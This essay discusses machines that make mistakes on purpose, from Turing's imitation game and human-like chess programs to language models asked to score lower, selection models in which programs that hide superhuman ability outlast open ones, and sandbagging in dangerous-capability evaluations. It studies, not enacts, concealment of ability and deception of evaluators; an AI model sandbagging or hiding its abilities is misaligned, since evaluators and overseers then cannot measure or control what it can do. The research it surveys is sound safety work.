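|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 4 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 6 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 7 | 1 | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Thousands | 4 + 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten-thousands | 3 + 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without the carry, 9 and 7 make 16, which still leaves a 1 to carry into the thousands, so only one digit changes and the answer is 105621. A person could also get this answer by remembering the carry but thinking that 9 and 7 make 15. Both slips are familiar to people who have done sums by hand.

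A program that changed one digit of the right answer at random could print 53 different wrong answers. Forgetting a single carry produces only three of them, 105711, 105621 and 104721. Many of the others are hard to explain as human slips. To get 405721, a person would have to add four columns correctly and then add 3 and 7 to get 40.

Suppose, for illustration, that people get 5% of such sums wrong, and 60% of their wrong answers come from one forgotten carry. A machine also gets 5% wrong, but it changes a digit at random, so only about 6% of its wrong answers look like a forgotten carry. Counting mistakes won't help a judge tell them apart, because both make the same number. But if she checks each wrong answer for a forgotten carry, she will be 95% sure that she is talking to a machine after four or five mistakes, or nearly 90 sums. She would be equally sure about a machine that never makes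 a mistake after only about 58 sums, so even badly chosen mistakes help the machine somewhat.

### The right sort of answer

Turing's other example of a machine that gives inexact answers on purpose is a digital computer imitating a differential analyser. He uses it to answer critics who say that a digital machine can't imitate the nervous system, which works with continuous quantities. The computer can't predict the analyser's exact output, but Turing says it can give "the right sort of answer". If asked for the value of π, it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of, for example, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06.

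A real analyser could print any of these values, so no single answer reveals the computer, but a series of answers might. Suppose the judge knows how often the analyser gives each value. If the computer always answered 3.14, she would be 95% sure of it after five answers, although 3.14 is the most likely answer each time. If it chose each of the five values equally often, she would need about eight. To avoid detection, the computer has to match the whole distribution of the analyser's answers. Turing made the values above 3.14 slightly more likely than those below it, which makes sense because π is about 3.1416.

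Turing's computer picks its answer at random each time it is asked for π. A real analyser with a worn part might instead print 3.15 all afternoon, and a judge who kept asking could notice the difference. Human mistakes also differ in whether they repeat. Someone who never learned to carry properly will get one sum after another wrong, while someone who was distracted will probably get the same sum right the second time.

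A machine that imitates human error therefore has to meet four requirements. It must make mistakes at the right rate. It must make them on the right questions, since a person who fails at long division can still add 2 and 2. Its wrong answers must be ones that people might give. Its mistakes must also be consistent over time, as if one person had made them all. But too much consistency is also a risk, since Turing expected a rigged machine to give itself away by repeating the same sort of mistake.

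### Learning to blunder at chess

Chess is a good place to test these requirements because websites have records of hundreds of millions of games between players of every skill level, and chess programs can measure how bad each move was.

Chess programs have been far too strong for human opponents for years, so websites weaken them, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they search. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested whether this makes a program play like a weaker person. They took positions from real games on the website Lichess and counted how often a program chose the human player's move.

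A weakened Stockfish may lose about as often as a human beginner, but it doesn't play the moves a beginner would. Fifteen weakened versions of Stockfish, the leading chess program at the time, matched the human move in only 33% to 41% of positions. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was the best predictor even of fairly weak players, though it played far better than they did.

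McIlroy-Young and colleagues then built Maia, which learns its mistakes from people. It uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, a strong chess program that learns by playing against itself, but they trained it to predict a human's next move. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players of similar strength. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman play on that many games, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain why Maia plays like an amateur.

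Maia matched human moves up to 53% of the time, compared with 46% for the best version of Leela. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players near the skill level it had learned from. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders, moves that reduce a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Looking ahead makes a chess program stronger, but when McIlroy-Young and colleagues let Maia do so before choosing a move, its match with human play fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

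*Maia-2* (2024) describes Maia's successor, a single program with an adjustable skill level. It gives higher probabilities than the original to the moves people actually played, with the largest improvement on their errors and blunders. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for Maia on the same positions.

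Maia also mostly makes the kinds of mistakes that people make. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested it for biases that chess writers have documented in people and found most of them, including a preference for captures and checks over quieter moves. But people also tend to overlook good moves that go backwards, and Maia was no more reluctant than Leela to retreat.

### The most likely move is not always the most human

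A program can get a high matching score without imitating players well. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the measure because it ignores the variability of human choices. Suppose 40% of weak players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% are divided equally among six blunders. A program that always plays the most popular move will play the best move every time. It matches 40% of the players, the highest score possible, but it never blunders in a position where most of them do.

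A program that chose at random in the same proportions as the players would match only 22% of them. Yet it would be the better imitation because its choices would vary as theirs do, just as Turing's computer doesn't always answer 3.14. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had Maia choose its most likely move, which suits a test of prediction. An opponent who played it repeatedly might find it more consistent than a person of the same standard.

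Consistency over time is even harder, because Maia and Maia-2 learned from large groups of players. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work showing that individual players can be reliably identified from just a few of their games. People evidently have their own styles of play, and presumably make their own kinds of mistakes. A program that made one player's mistakes in the opening and another's in the endgame could pass for human in each position without resembling any one person.

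*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts Maia-2 to individual players. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, the method first learns the habits of a pool of players with about 2,500 games each. It then identifies which of them a new player resembles and starts from there, so it needs far fewer games from the new player.

### What a beginner setting leaves intact

Maia-2 learned its mistakes from people, so they might seem genuine. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether the program loses its chess knowledge at a low skill setting or keeps it but doesn't use it. They collected more than a million positions in which the same program blunders at its lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones.

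First, the researchers looked for 172 chess concepts in the program's internal calculations, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. They trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to detect each concept. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly varied between the beginner and expert settings. This alone doesn't show that the program could have played better, since a human beginner can also see a threat and respond to it badly.

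In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a move. In positions not used in the training, the share of best moves at the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the improvement remained when they trained the new layer only on calculations from the highest setting and then applied it at the lower ones.

The calculations behind a blunder therefore contained most of what the program needed to find the best move. Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 could solve at a higher setting, so these figures don't show that it has the information to find the best move in every position. The new layer also learned from examples of best moves.

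In these positions, Maia-2's blunders are feigned in the same sense as the wrong sums a language model gives when it plays a child. Somebody chose the low skill setting, and at a higher one the program plays the right move. This is true even though it learned from real human mistakes. The original Maia is harder to classify, because the version trained on weak players' games has no expert setting. Its blunders may be genuine, or there may be another way to get better moves from it.

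### Asking for part of a score

A user can ask a language model to do worse, even though it has no skill setting. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can lower their scores by a stated amount, and whether a lowered score looks like real weakness.

They assembled 1,985 problems in mathematics, programming, multiple-choice reasoning and the use of software tools. To estimate how hard each problem was, they gave them all to six openly available models, each at two randomness settings. They then judged a weakened model by whether it reached the requested score, lost more marks on hard problems than on easy ones, and gave the same sorts of wrong answers as a model that really is weaker.

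These three tests correspond to the first three requirements for imitating a person. But Gan and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family as the comparison, so a model could pass all three and still fail in ways no person would. They also did not test consistency over time.

In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 250 of the multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The models were asked to answer at a given percentage of their normal ability. The table shows the share of questions each model got right.

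| Level requested | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.968 | 0.976 |
| 80% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 60% | 0.980 | 0.916 |
| 40% | 0.224 | 0.128 |
| 30% | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| 20% | 0.012 | no result |

Claude should have scored about 0.58 when asked for 60% of its ability, but it did slightly better than normal. At 40% it should have scored 0.39, but it scored 0.224, a little below the 0.25 expected from guessing. At 20% it got only three of 250 questions right. Gemini followed much the same pattern.

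The sudden drop may have happened because the two models were given only a target percentage for the whole test and had to work out for themselves which questions to miss, whereas Turing told his computer how often to give each value of π. The models seem to have treated a high target as a request to answer normally and a low one as a request to be wrong.

A persona lowered the score in a more natural way. When Gan and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner student, its score fell from 0.968 to 0.320, and its answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters. Three other instructions, including one to imitate a weak model, left its score at 0.976. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B fell only from 0.902 to 0.835 when answering as a beginner. So a persona can produce believable failure, but the user can't choose the score.

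### The right score with the wrong mistakes

Gan and colleagues controlled the score much better when they trained Qwen3.5-4B to copy the answers of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and varied the strength of the effect. On the multiple-choice questions, the scores were on average within 1.9 percentage points of the 80% and 60% targets.

The weakened model could still be recognized by its mistakes. At a strength where it scored 75%, close to the smaller model's 73%, it answered 41% of the hardest third of the questions correctly, compared with 15% for the smaller model. Their overall scores were close because the weakened model missed more of the easier questions.

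The weakened Qwen model also chose D for 46% of its answers. The smaller model that supplied its examples chose no letter more than 28% of the time, so the larger model had not simply copied the preference. As Gan and colleagues pushed the score lower, the preference grew until 97% of the new mistakes were Ds. Two models from Meta's Llama family developed a similar preference for A.

The overall pattern of mistakes was odd, but people who read the answers one at a time missed it because each mistake looked ordinary. Two annotators sorted 740 written answers by type of error, such as a slip in calculation or a misunderstanding of the question. On the reasoning problems, the weakened model and the really weaker one had nearly the same mix of errors.

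The result was better when the model had to use software tools. An answer then consists of a tool's name and several values, so the model cannot fail just by favouring one letter. The weakened Qwen model met all three criteria on these problems. Gan and colleagues could not confirm this with Llama because the smaller model they used for comparison could hardly use the tools.

### Scores too low for ignorance

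Claude's three right answers out of 250 are a sign of knowledge, by a principle neuropsychologists use to detect faked impairments. In a *symptom validity test*, the patient must choose an answer to every question, even when they say they don't know or can't remember. As with the system posing as a child, a score far below chance suggests that the patient knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

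On 40 questions with four options each, a guesser gets ten right on average. The probability of getting at most three right is

0.75<sup>40</sup> + 40 × 0.25 × 0.75<sup>39</sup> + 780 × 0.25<sup>2</sup> × 0.75<sup>38</sup> + 9,880 × 0.25<sup>3</sup> × 0.75<sup>37</sup>

or about 0.5%. The four terms are the chances of getting exactly none, one, two and three right, and the numbers 780 and 9,880 count the ways to choose which two or three questions those are. A patient with such a score has either been very unlucky or knows more than they admit.

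Gan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models, but they adjust for the four letters not being correct equally often. D was correct least often, on 23.7% of the questions, so someone who always chose D would score 0.237. No strategy that ignores the questions can be expected to score lower. A score of 0.012 is too far below that to be explained by luck.

Claude's 0.224 at the 40% request is below 0.237, but only by about three questions out of 250, so bad luck could explain it. Gemini's 0.128 on the same request is much too low to be explained that way. Claude's results for requests of 40% and above are not enough, alone, to show whether it avoided the right answers or stopped trying to find them.

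A misconception can also produce a very low score, and a score above chance does not show whether the test-taker was honest. Cacioli (2026) points out in *Below-Chance Blindness* that most people who fake an impairment do not score below chance, so clinicians combine several tests.

A machine that guesses looks more like an ignorant person than one that gets nearly everything wrong. For an imitator, scoring that low is therefore an unsuitable decision of the kind Turing had in mind.

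### Small models and favourite letters

Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher in Melbourne, tested whether below-chance scores would expose *sandbagging*, the AI safety term for underperforming on purpose in an evaluation. He gave three small language models 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, and told them to "deliberately underperform" and answer like a much weaker model. Random guessing would have scored about 10%.

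None of the 12 combinations of model and subject produced a score significantly below chance. The lowest was 15.6%. When told to do worse, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini gave mostly the same answers as before. Llama-3-8B did do worse, but by favouring the middle of the list. It chose E for 32% of its answers and F for 26%, wherever the right answer was.

The models that ignored a general instruction to do badly were able to avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3.0%. They needed to be told what to do with each question, much as Claude and Gemini needed more than a percentage.

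Llama might have preferred E because of the questions, for example if the most tempting wrong answers happened to be there. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by moving the options to different letters. Llama still chose E about half the time. It got 72.1% of the questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall when it was trying to do well.

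The 4.3% is well below chance, but it isn't evidence that Llama recognised the right answers at A and avoided them, because it rarely chose A at all. Its preference for E also wasn't a fixed rule. When the options moved, it kept the same letter for only 37% of the questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof that it was following position. It still chose E almost as often overall, but not always for the same questions.

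A bored student might also tick the same box repeatedly, so favouring one letter isn't inhuman in itself. But it is a poor imitation of a weaker student who is trying, because that student would get the easy questions right whichever letter was correct.

Llama did keep some of this pattern in a third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), which gave six different instructions to Llama-3-8B and the later Llama-3.1-8B. When plainly asked to underperform, both models concentrated their answers on one letter but still did better on easy questions than on hard ones, so their answers evidently depended partly on what the questions said.

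The strangest result came from a two-step instruction to work out the most likely answer and then choose a different one. Llama-3-8B chose the letter I for 99.9% of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B chose it for 87.4%. Both models also chose I every time Cacioli asked for a letter in the same format without showing a question.

Turing's machine has to carry out the same two steps, and its wrong answer must also be one that a person might give. The Llama models may have been too small for this, and Cacioli tested only one such instruction. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently find the right answer and choose another, since they did so on nearly every question when the target was low enough, but that was too often.

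## What happens when programs are selected for seeming human

A builder with several programs can have a judge question them all, then copy the ones that seem most human and discard the rest. Repeating this over many rounds breeds programs much as farmers breed cattle. Turing proposed something similar in 1950. He suggested teaching one simple child-machine, then trying another to see whether it learned better or worse. He compared this to evolution, with the child-machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

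Turing hoped that his method would be faster than evolution, because the survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages". An experimenter can use intelligence instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. If he can find the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of a change that will fix it.

Turing's experimenter assesses how well a machine learns. He could use the same method to assess how human it seems, but he would then count different things as weaknesses. If judges keep recognising a machine by its perfect arithmetic, for example, he can make the machine worse at arithmetic, or he can keep its skill and have it feign mistakes, which is what Turing proposed.

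The judge's verdict gives no reason to prefer either cure. Turing noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil gets at most one bit of information from each. In his example, a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. A verdict of "human" or "machine" also carries at most one bit, so the builder can't tell from it which answer gave the machine away, let alone what to change in the program.

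A builder who selects programs by judges' verdicts may not know which fix he has ended up with. Turing called this kind of method "largely experimental" and said it can produce a machine whose engineers can't satisfactorily describe how it works.

### Four kinds of program

To see what such breeding would do, suppose a large population has equal numbers of four types of program. The first is better than people at many things and shows it, so judges take it for human only 20% of the time. The second is just as capable but hides it, and passes 50% of the time. The third has human-level ability and also passes 50% of the time. The fourth is a weak mimic that uses stock phrases and good excuses, and passes 35% of the time.

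Every round, the builder copies each program in proportion to how often it passes. A type's new share of the population is its old share times its pass rate, divided by the population's average pass rate.

| Type of program | Pass rate | Start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman, open | 0.20 | 25% | 13% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Superhuman, concealing | 0.50 | 25% | 32% | 46% | 49% |
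| Human-level | 0.50 | 25% | 32% | 46% | 49% |
| Weak mimic | 0.35 | 25% | 23% | 8% | 1.4% |

After five rounds, 46% of the programs are still superhuman, compared with 50% at the start, but only about one program in 200 still gives superhuman answers to the judge. Somebody who read the transcripts might wrongly conclude that the builder had bred superhuman ability out of the population.

The test quickly removes programs that show a skill openly, but it can't distinguish programs that hide the skill from programs that lack it. Both types pass equally often, so their ratio stays at one to one however many rounds the builder runs. In a small population, chance would eventually eliminate one type, as it does with equally fit variants of a gene, and either could survive.

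A program that is less capable than a person is also at a disadvantage, because a person can do things it can't. Selection for seeming human therefore favours improvement in programs below the human level, and favours hiding abilities or actually lacking them only above that level.

### What breaks the tie

The tie lasts only if programs are selected solely for passing the test. Suppose the owner also uses the programs to do accounts, and makes 10% more copies of those that do this very well. Concealing programs then gain 10% on human-level ones each round, and outnumber them by almost seven to one after 20 rounds.

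A program that hides its arithmetic from the judge is useful for outside work, such as keeping accounts, only if it still uses that arithmetic there. If it made mistakes everywhere, it would be no more useful than a program that couldn't add. Rewarding outside work therefore favours programs that behave differently when a judge is present, provided something in the situation lets them tell whether one is.

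The openly superhuman programs would earn the same bonus for their accounts, but they would never catch up with the concealing ones because they would still fail the judge's test more often. If the bonus were large enough, the open programs could overtake the human-level ones. For example, if good accounts tripled the number of copies, an open program would score 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a human-level program and 1.5 for a concealing one.

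Concealment also puts a program at a disadvantage, because it takes memory and computing time to store the skill, work out the right answer and then find a believable wrong one. The program may also slip and reveal its skill. If slips lose it one in every 50 games that it would otherwise have won, its pass rate falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and without any outside reward the human-level programs outnumber it two to one after about 35 rounds. With the 10% bonus, it can lose up to about 9% of those games before real limitation becomes the better strategy.

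How easily each type arises also matters, because a builder can only copy programs he already has. If he starts with a very capable program, a few lines of instructions may be enough to make it act less able, as the persona prompt did for GPT-4.5. Removing the ability itself would probably take retraining, which he would have to do without damaging anything else. Programs that conceal an ability would then appear sooner and more often than programs that lack it.

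Maia-2, the chess program with an adjustable skill level, seems to have kept a hidden skill because that skill was useful elsewhere. Its training rewarded it for predicting experts' moves as well as beginners', so it needed the knowledge behind good moves. At its beginner setting, it kept most of that knowledge but didn't use it. Maia-2 wasn't selected to deceive a judge, but a program trained only to predict beginners would have had less need for expert knowledge.

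### When deception adds to capability

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) presents a more general model of selection, in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. That amount is the program's fitness. Harris shows that fitness need not rise over time, because a program might design successors worse than itself.

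Fitness does rise to the highest value the programs can reach, or arbitrarily close to it, if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself that has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. The locked copies keep the population from losing a good design once it has been found.

Harris then supposes that human evaluators reward two things, real capability and skill at deceiving them. He describes each program by a capability *c* and a deception strategy *d*, and adds their contributions:

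*f*(*c*, *d*) = *f*<sub>C</sub>(*c*) + *f*<sub>D</sub>(*d*)

He assumes that any level of capability can go with any level of deception, and that successors inherit the two separately. A deceptive program is therefore as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor.

Under these assumptions, evolution maximises both capability and deception. Suppose capability can contribute at most 6 units of fitness and deception at most 4. A program can then reach the maximum of 10 only with the full 6 and the full 4. If the population's average fitness reaches 9.9, capability must contribute at least 5.9 on average and deception at least 3.9, so a population of honest programs cannot come close to the maximum.

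A human-likeness test doesn't fit Harris's model, in which more capability always helps a program and deception makes it look better than it is. In the imitation game, a program does worse if it shows superhuman ability, and deception makes it look less capable than it is.

The two qualities also stop being independent, because the benefit of concealment depends on how much ability a program has to hide. In the invented example, superhuman ability lowers an open program's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.2, and hiding that ability raises it again by 0.3. A human-level program has no superhuman ability to hide, so it gains nothing from the same concealment, and if it adds deliberate mistakes to its real ones it will probably do worse. If the two effects simply added up, its pass rate would instead rise to 0.8.

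So Harris's result about deception doesn't apply directly, but his more general theorem does, because it doesn't require fitness to be a sum. In the invented example the highest fitness is 0.5, and the theorem correctly predicts that nearly all the programs will end up with that fitness. Two types have it, and the theorem doesn't determine how common each will be. If programs also get extra copies for useful work outside the test, and hiding their ability lowers their fitness only slightly, then only the concealing type has the highest fitness. The population ends up capable and deceptive, much as it does when fitness is Harris's sum.

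Harris acknowledges that his model is extremely simple and leaves out communication between AI systems and any change in behaviour in response to what people do. That omission matters for the imitation game, where judges can learn that machines make mistakes on purpose and so change which programs pass. He provisionally concludes that people should allocate computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, rather than by human judgment. Programs might still find ways to score well without doing what the task was meant to measure, but they would gain nothing from deceiving human evaluators.

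### Training on the judge's verdict

In reinforcement learning, builders of language models often have one model write several answers to the same question, then score the answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more probable. This selects among ways of answering rather than among whole programs, which builders rarely copy in proportion to their success.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used this method with a score for seeming human. They wanted a model that could stand in for a particular user, for example to let developers test an assistant on it. A second language model, acting as judge, saw some of the user's earlier messages and two replies, one from the real user and one from the model in training. It rated which reply was more likely to be real on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 strongly favored the imitation.

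The reward rose with the judge's rating but stopped rising at 5. In early experiments without this cap, the model learned to write replies that the judge found more human than the real user's. Similarly, human judges found GPT-4.5 more human than real people when it played a teenager.

The training worked, at least in conversation. When 360 people compared real and imitated replies, they chose the model's reply 57% of the time in chats with an assistant, up from 49% before reinforcement learning. In Reddit discussions, the figure rose from 41% to 50%.

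GPT-5 and a very large Qwen model are both much more capable than the small Qwen model that Wang and colleagues trained. Without that training, however, they seemed hardly more human than the small model did before it. Their replies tended to be long and full of hedges, like an assistant's. They resemble the openly superhuman programs in the invented example, although their manner seems to have revealed them as machines more than their accuracy did.

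It isn't clear whether the trained model became less able or only stopped showing what it could do. Wang and colleagues scored its replies for human-likeness, for similarity to what the user had written and for how well they fitted the conversation and the user. A model could score well on all of these whether or not it was still good at arithmetic. They trained it by adding a small set of adjustable weights and leaving the original weights unchanged, so they could in principle recover the old abilities by removing the added weights. To find out what the trained model itself can still do, someone would have to test it and ask for accurate answers.

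An imitation test can also make a model more accurate. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was rewarded for being mistaken for a much stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The stronger model read each answer and estimated the probability that it had written the answer itself. The small model was never shown correct answers or any of the stronger model's answers.

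As the student got better at passing for its teacher, it also answered more questions correctly. Its accuracy on new questions rose by 13.0 percentage points in school mathematics, 12.4 in commonsense reasoning, 11.9 in writing database queries and 5.4 in programming. In commonsense reasoning, the teacher labeled only about 35% of the answers it had written as its own, but it was more likely to label correct answers that way than wrong ones.

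The reward raised accuracy because the target was more accurate than the imitator. The weak mimic in the invented example would likewise benefit from becoming more like a person. The experiment gives no evidence about a student that is already better than its teacher, as Turing's machine is at arithmetic. Such a student would presumably lose marks for answering correctly where its teacher usually fails, if the teacher could recognise the difference.

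### Prediction, ratings and right answers

Most language models are trained in several stages, with different rewards that push the model toward different behavior. None of these stages uses a judge who tries to tell whether the model is a human or a machine.

In the first stage, when a model learns to predict human text, its penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the person wrote. If people get a certain sum right 95% of the time, the model does best by giving the right answer a probability of 95%. A model that gave it 100% would incur an infinite penalty the first time a person got the sum wrong. This stage therefore rewards human errors, but only where people would make them, so the model can't do well by being bad at sums in general.

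In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people's behaviour, including their mistakes. They collected almost 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychological experiments. In one experiment, participants pressed one key for real English words and another for invented ones. One person correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane". A model got credit for predicting that mistake.

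*Base models*, which have only learned to predict text, predicted people better in almost every comparison than the same models after further training. Training to follow instructions made the predictions worse by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and training to reason step by step made them worse by 0.14. These effects are small but have been growing. For instruction training, the gap was 0.02 in the Qwen2 models and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models became better at predicting people with each generation.

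Binz and colleagues tested whether the loss arose only because the further training had made the models too consistent to match people's varied answers. They looked only at each model's most likely answer and found that consistency couldn't explain the whole loss. The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that people reason with rules of thumb, which base models pick up and training for correct reasoning then overwrites.

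This is a change in what developers reward, not an unavoidable effect of extra training. Centaur, a model trained further on human responses, became better at predicting people even in tasks it hadn't seen. By contrast, describing the participant to a model made almost no difference to its predictions. A persona can evidently persuade a judge that a model is a person without making the model much better at predicting what a particular person will do.

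Many developers also train models on human ratings, in which people compare answers and choose the one they prefer. Raters usually have no reason to care whether an answer could have come from a person. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measured how human a text's tone is by using a small language model to estimate whether "he said" or "she said" would fit before it better than "it said". Across more than 400,000 examples, users tended to prefer answers with a less human tone. Some said that friendly phrases such as "happy to help" made answers longer and less informative.

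Tone is different from accuracy, but a more human tone can make a correct answer sound unsure. Cheng and colleagues give "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" as one example of a more human answer to a question about the capital of Malawi. Sounding unsure might help a machine in the imitation game, but a user who wants to know the capital would prefer the plain answer.

Training a model on people's ratings can also make it less like people by making it better behaved. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared base models with versions trained on ratings, using about 10,000 decisions that people had made in bargaining and other games with several rounds. The base model predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. They suggest this is because raters approve of fair and cooperative behaviour, while real players bluff and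 retaliate. The base models still predicted better when the models were instructed to predict what a human would do.

The result reversed in simpler situations, where people stay closer to what theory recommends. The trained models were better at predicting choices between lotteries and choices in single-round games. Shapira and colleagues therefore disagree somewhat with Binz and colleagues, who found a loss in every area of psychology they examined. The two groups used different measures, which may explain the disagreement. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ratings select models for seeming human.

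Ratings may still reward the kind of deception in Harris's model. A rater who can't check an answer may prefer one that sounds right to one that admits uncertainty. The ratings then reward a program for hiding its ignorance, as the chatbots of the 1990s did, but not for hiding its competence.

Finally, developers train models on problems with answers that a computer can check. The score depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a model gains nothing by giving 105621 instead of the correct 105721, or by pausing to seem human. Of the training methods now in common use, this one is the most directly opposed to the imitation game. This is consistent with the finding that reasoning models, which usually get a lot of this training, were slightly less human-like than models trained only to follow instructions.

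When a model writes four answers and all four are wrong, right-or-wrong marking scores each one zero and provides no basis for preferring any of them. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, the teacher's opinion produced larger gains than this marking in commonsense reasoning and database queries, apparently because the teacher was more likely to claim a partly correct answer as its own.

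Models today are first trained to predict what people write, errors included, and then mostly to show their abilities openly. The resulting model normally answers as correctly as it can, but it has also learned a great deal about the mistakes people make. A user can often get it to hide its abilities by asking, so nobody needs to select for concealment.

### People who write worse to seem human

Schools and universities have begun to apply a human-likeness test to people. They use AI-text detectors, which estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. A student whose teacher uses one is in the position of the hidden human in Turing's game, and may learn to avoid writing that looks machine-generated.

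In the TechSpot article *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, Jacobs describes a student's essay about a Kurt Vonnegut story that a detector marked as 18% AI-written. The score fell to zero when the student changed "devoid" to "without". Dadland Maye, a writing instructor, described a student who had always written her own work but began running her drafts through AI tools to see whether a detector would flag them. These individual stories don't show how many students deliberately write more plainly.

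Some evidence suggests that good vocabulary can make a text look machine-written to AI detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that, outside science and engineering, texts with longer words and more academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores from the two detectors it tested. But the effect depends on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on more than 135,000 academic manuscripts by non-native English writers and on a professionally edited version of each. The edits raised the scores from some detectors and lowered those from others. The detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from none to all of the human-written texts.

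Without access to the detector, a student therefore can't be sure that writing worse will make them seem more human. Students who do use AI to write their essays have better tools for seeming human. Entrepreneur's *Students Are Increasingly Using AI to Cheat*, which summarises a New York Times report, describes "humanizer" programs that vary sentence length and sometimes add slang or small errors. Other programs slowly type a finished essay into a document, with pauses, backspaces and occasional misspellings, much as Weintraub's program did for the judges in 1991. In tests described in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a humanizer reduced the share of AI-labelled texts that detectors caught to less than 4%.

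So the detectors can flag an honest student's work for a word like "devoid" and miss text from a machine that has learned to misspell. A growing number of American universities, including Yale and Cornell, have banned or discouraged the use of detectors as the main evidence of cheating, according to *Grappling with homework scams, US universities shun AI detectors*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Some professors now pair written assignments with oral exams, where students have no reason to simplify their vocabulary to avoid being flagged.

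## From seeming human to seeming incapable: sandbagging in capability evaluations

A student who changes "devoid" to "without" to satisfy an AI detector is trying to seem human. Another student, who doesn't care whether her answers look human, gets questions wrong on purpose in a placement test so that the school will put her in an easier class. AI developers and governments now test language models for dangerous abilities, and a high score may lead them to restrict or retrain a model. This gives the model, or the company that wants to sell it, a possible reason to hide its abilities as the second student does.

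The AI safety researcher Teun van der Weij and colleagues define sandbagging in *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". *Strategic* means that the company or the AI system expects to benefit from the low score. They call it developer sandbagging when the company plans it and AI system sandbagging when the system does. They compare developer sandbagging to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which reduced their emissions only during official tests and emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Strategic underperformance counts as sandbagging even if the expected benefit never arrives.

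*Underperformance* means that the system does significantly worse than the best result anyone can get from it with current methods, such as better instructions or further training. That best result is hard to measure in practice, because further training may teach a system something new instead of bringing out an ability it already had. The word *evaluation* restricts the definition to tests of what a system can do. A model that underperforms in everyday work isn't sandbagging in this sense, and neither is one that behaves well only while people are testing its behaviour.

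*An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* describes a hypothetical company that accidentally trains a model on weaker models' answers to a well-known exam. When the model takes the exam, it repeats some of their wrong answers, although it could do better. This isn't sandbagging, because nobody planned it or hoped to gain from it. By the same reasoning, a language model that repeats common human errors because it learned from human text isn't sandbagging, even if those errors lower its score.

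### Other reasons for a low score

A model that gets a question about laboratory work wrong may not know the answer. It may have had too little time to reason, or the evaluator's instructions may have confused it. The test may also be too narrow. A model that is poor at Python but good at other programming languages will do badly on a Python test, and its score will understate its general programming ability.

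A model can also refuse to answer, which lowers its score as much as a mistake does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a report on pre-release tests of a family of models, includes a test of practical laboratory knowledge with 60 multiple-choice questions and an expert baseline of 80%. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% when OpenAI counted its refusals as failures and 83.8% when it counted them as correct answers.

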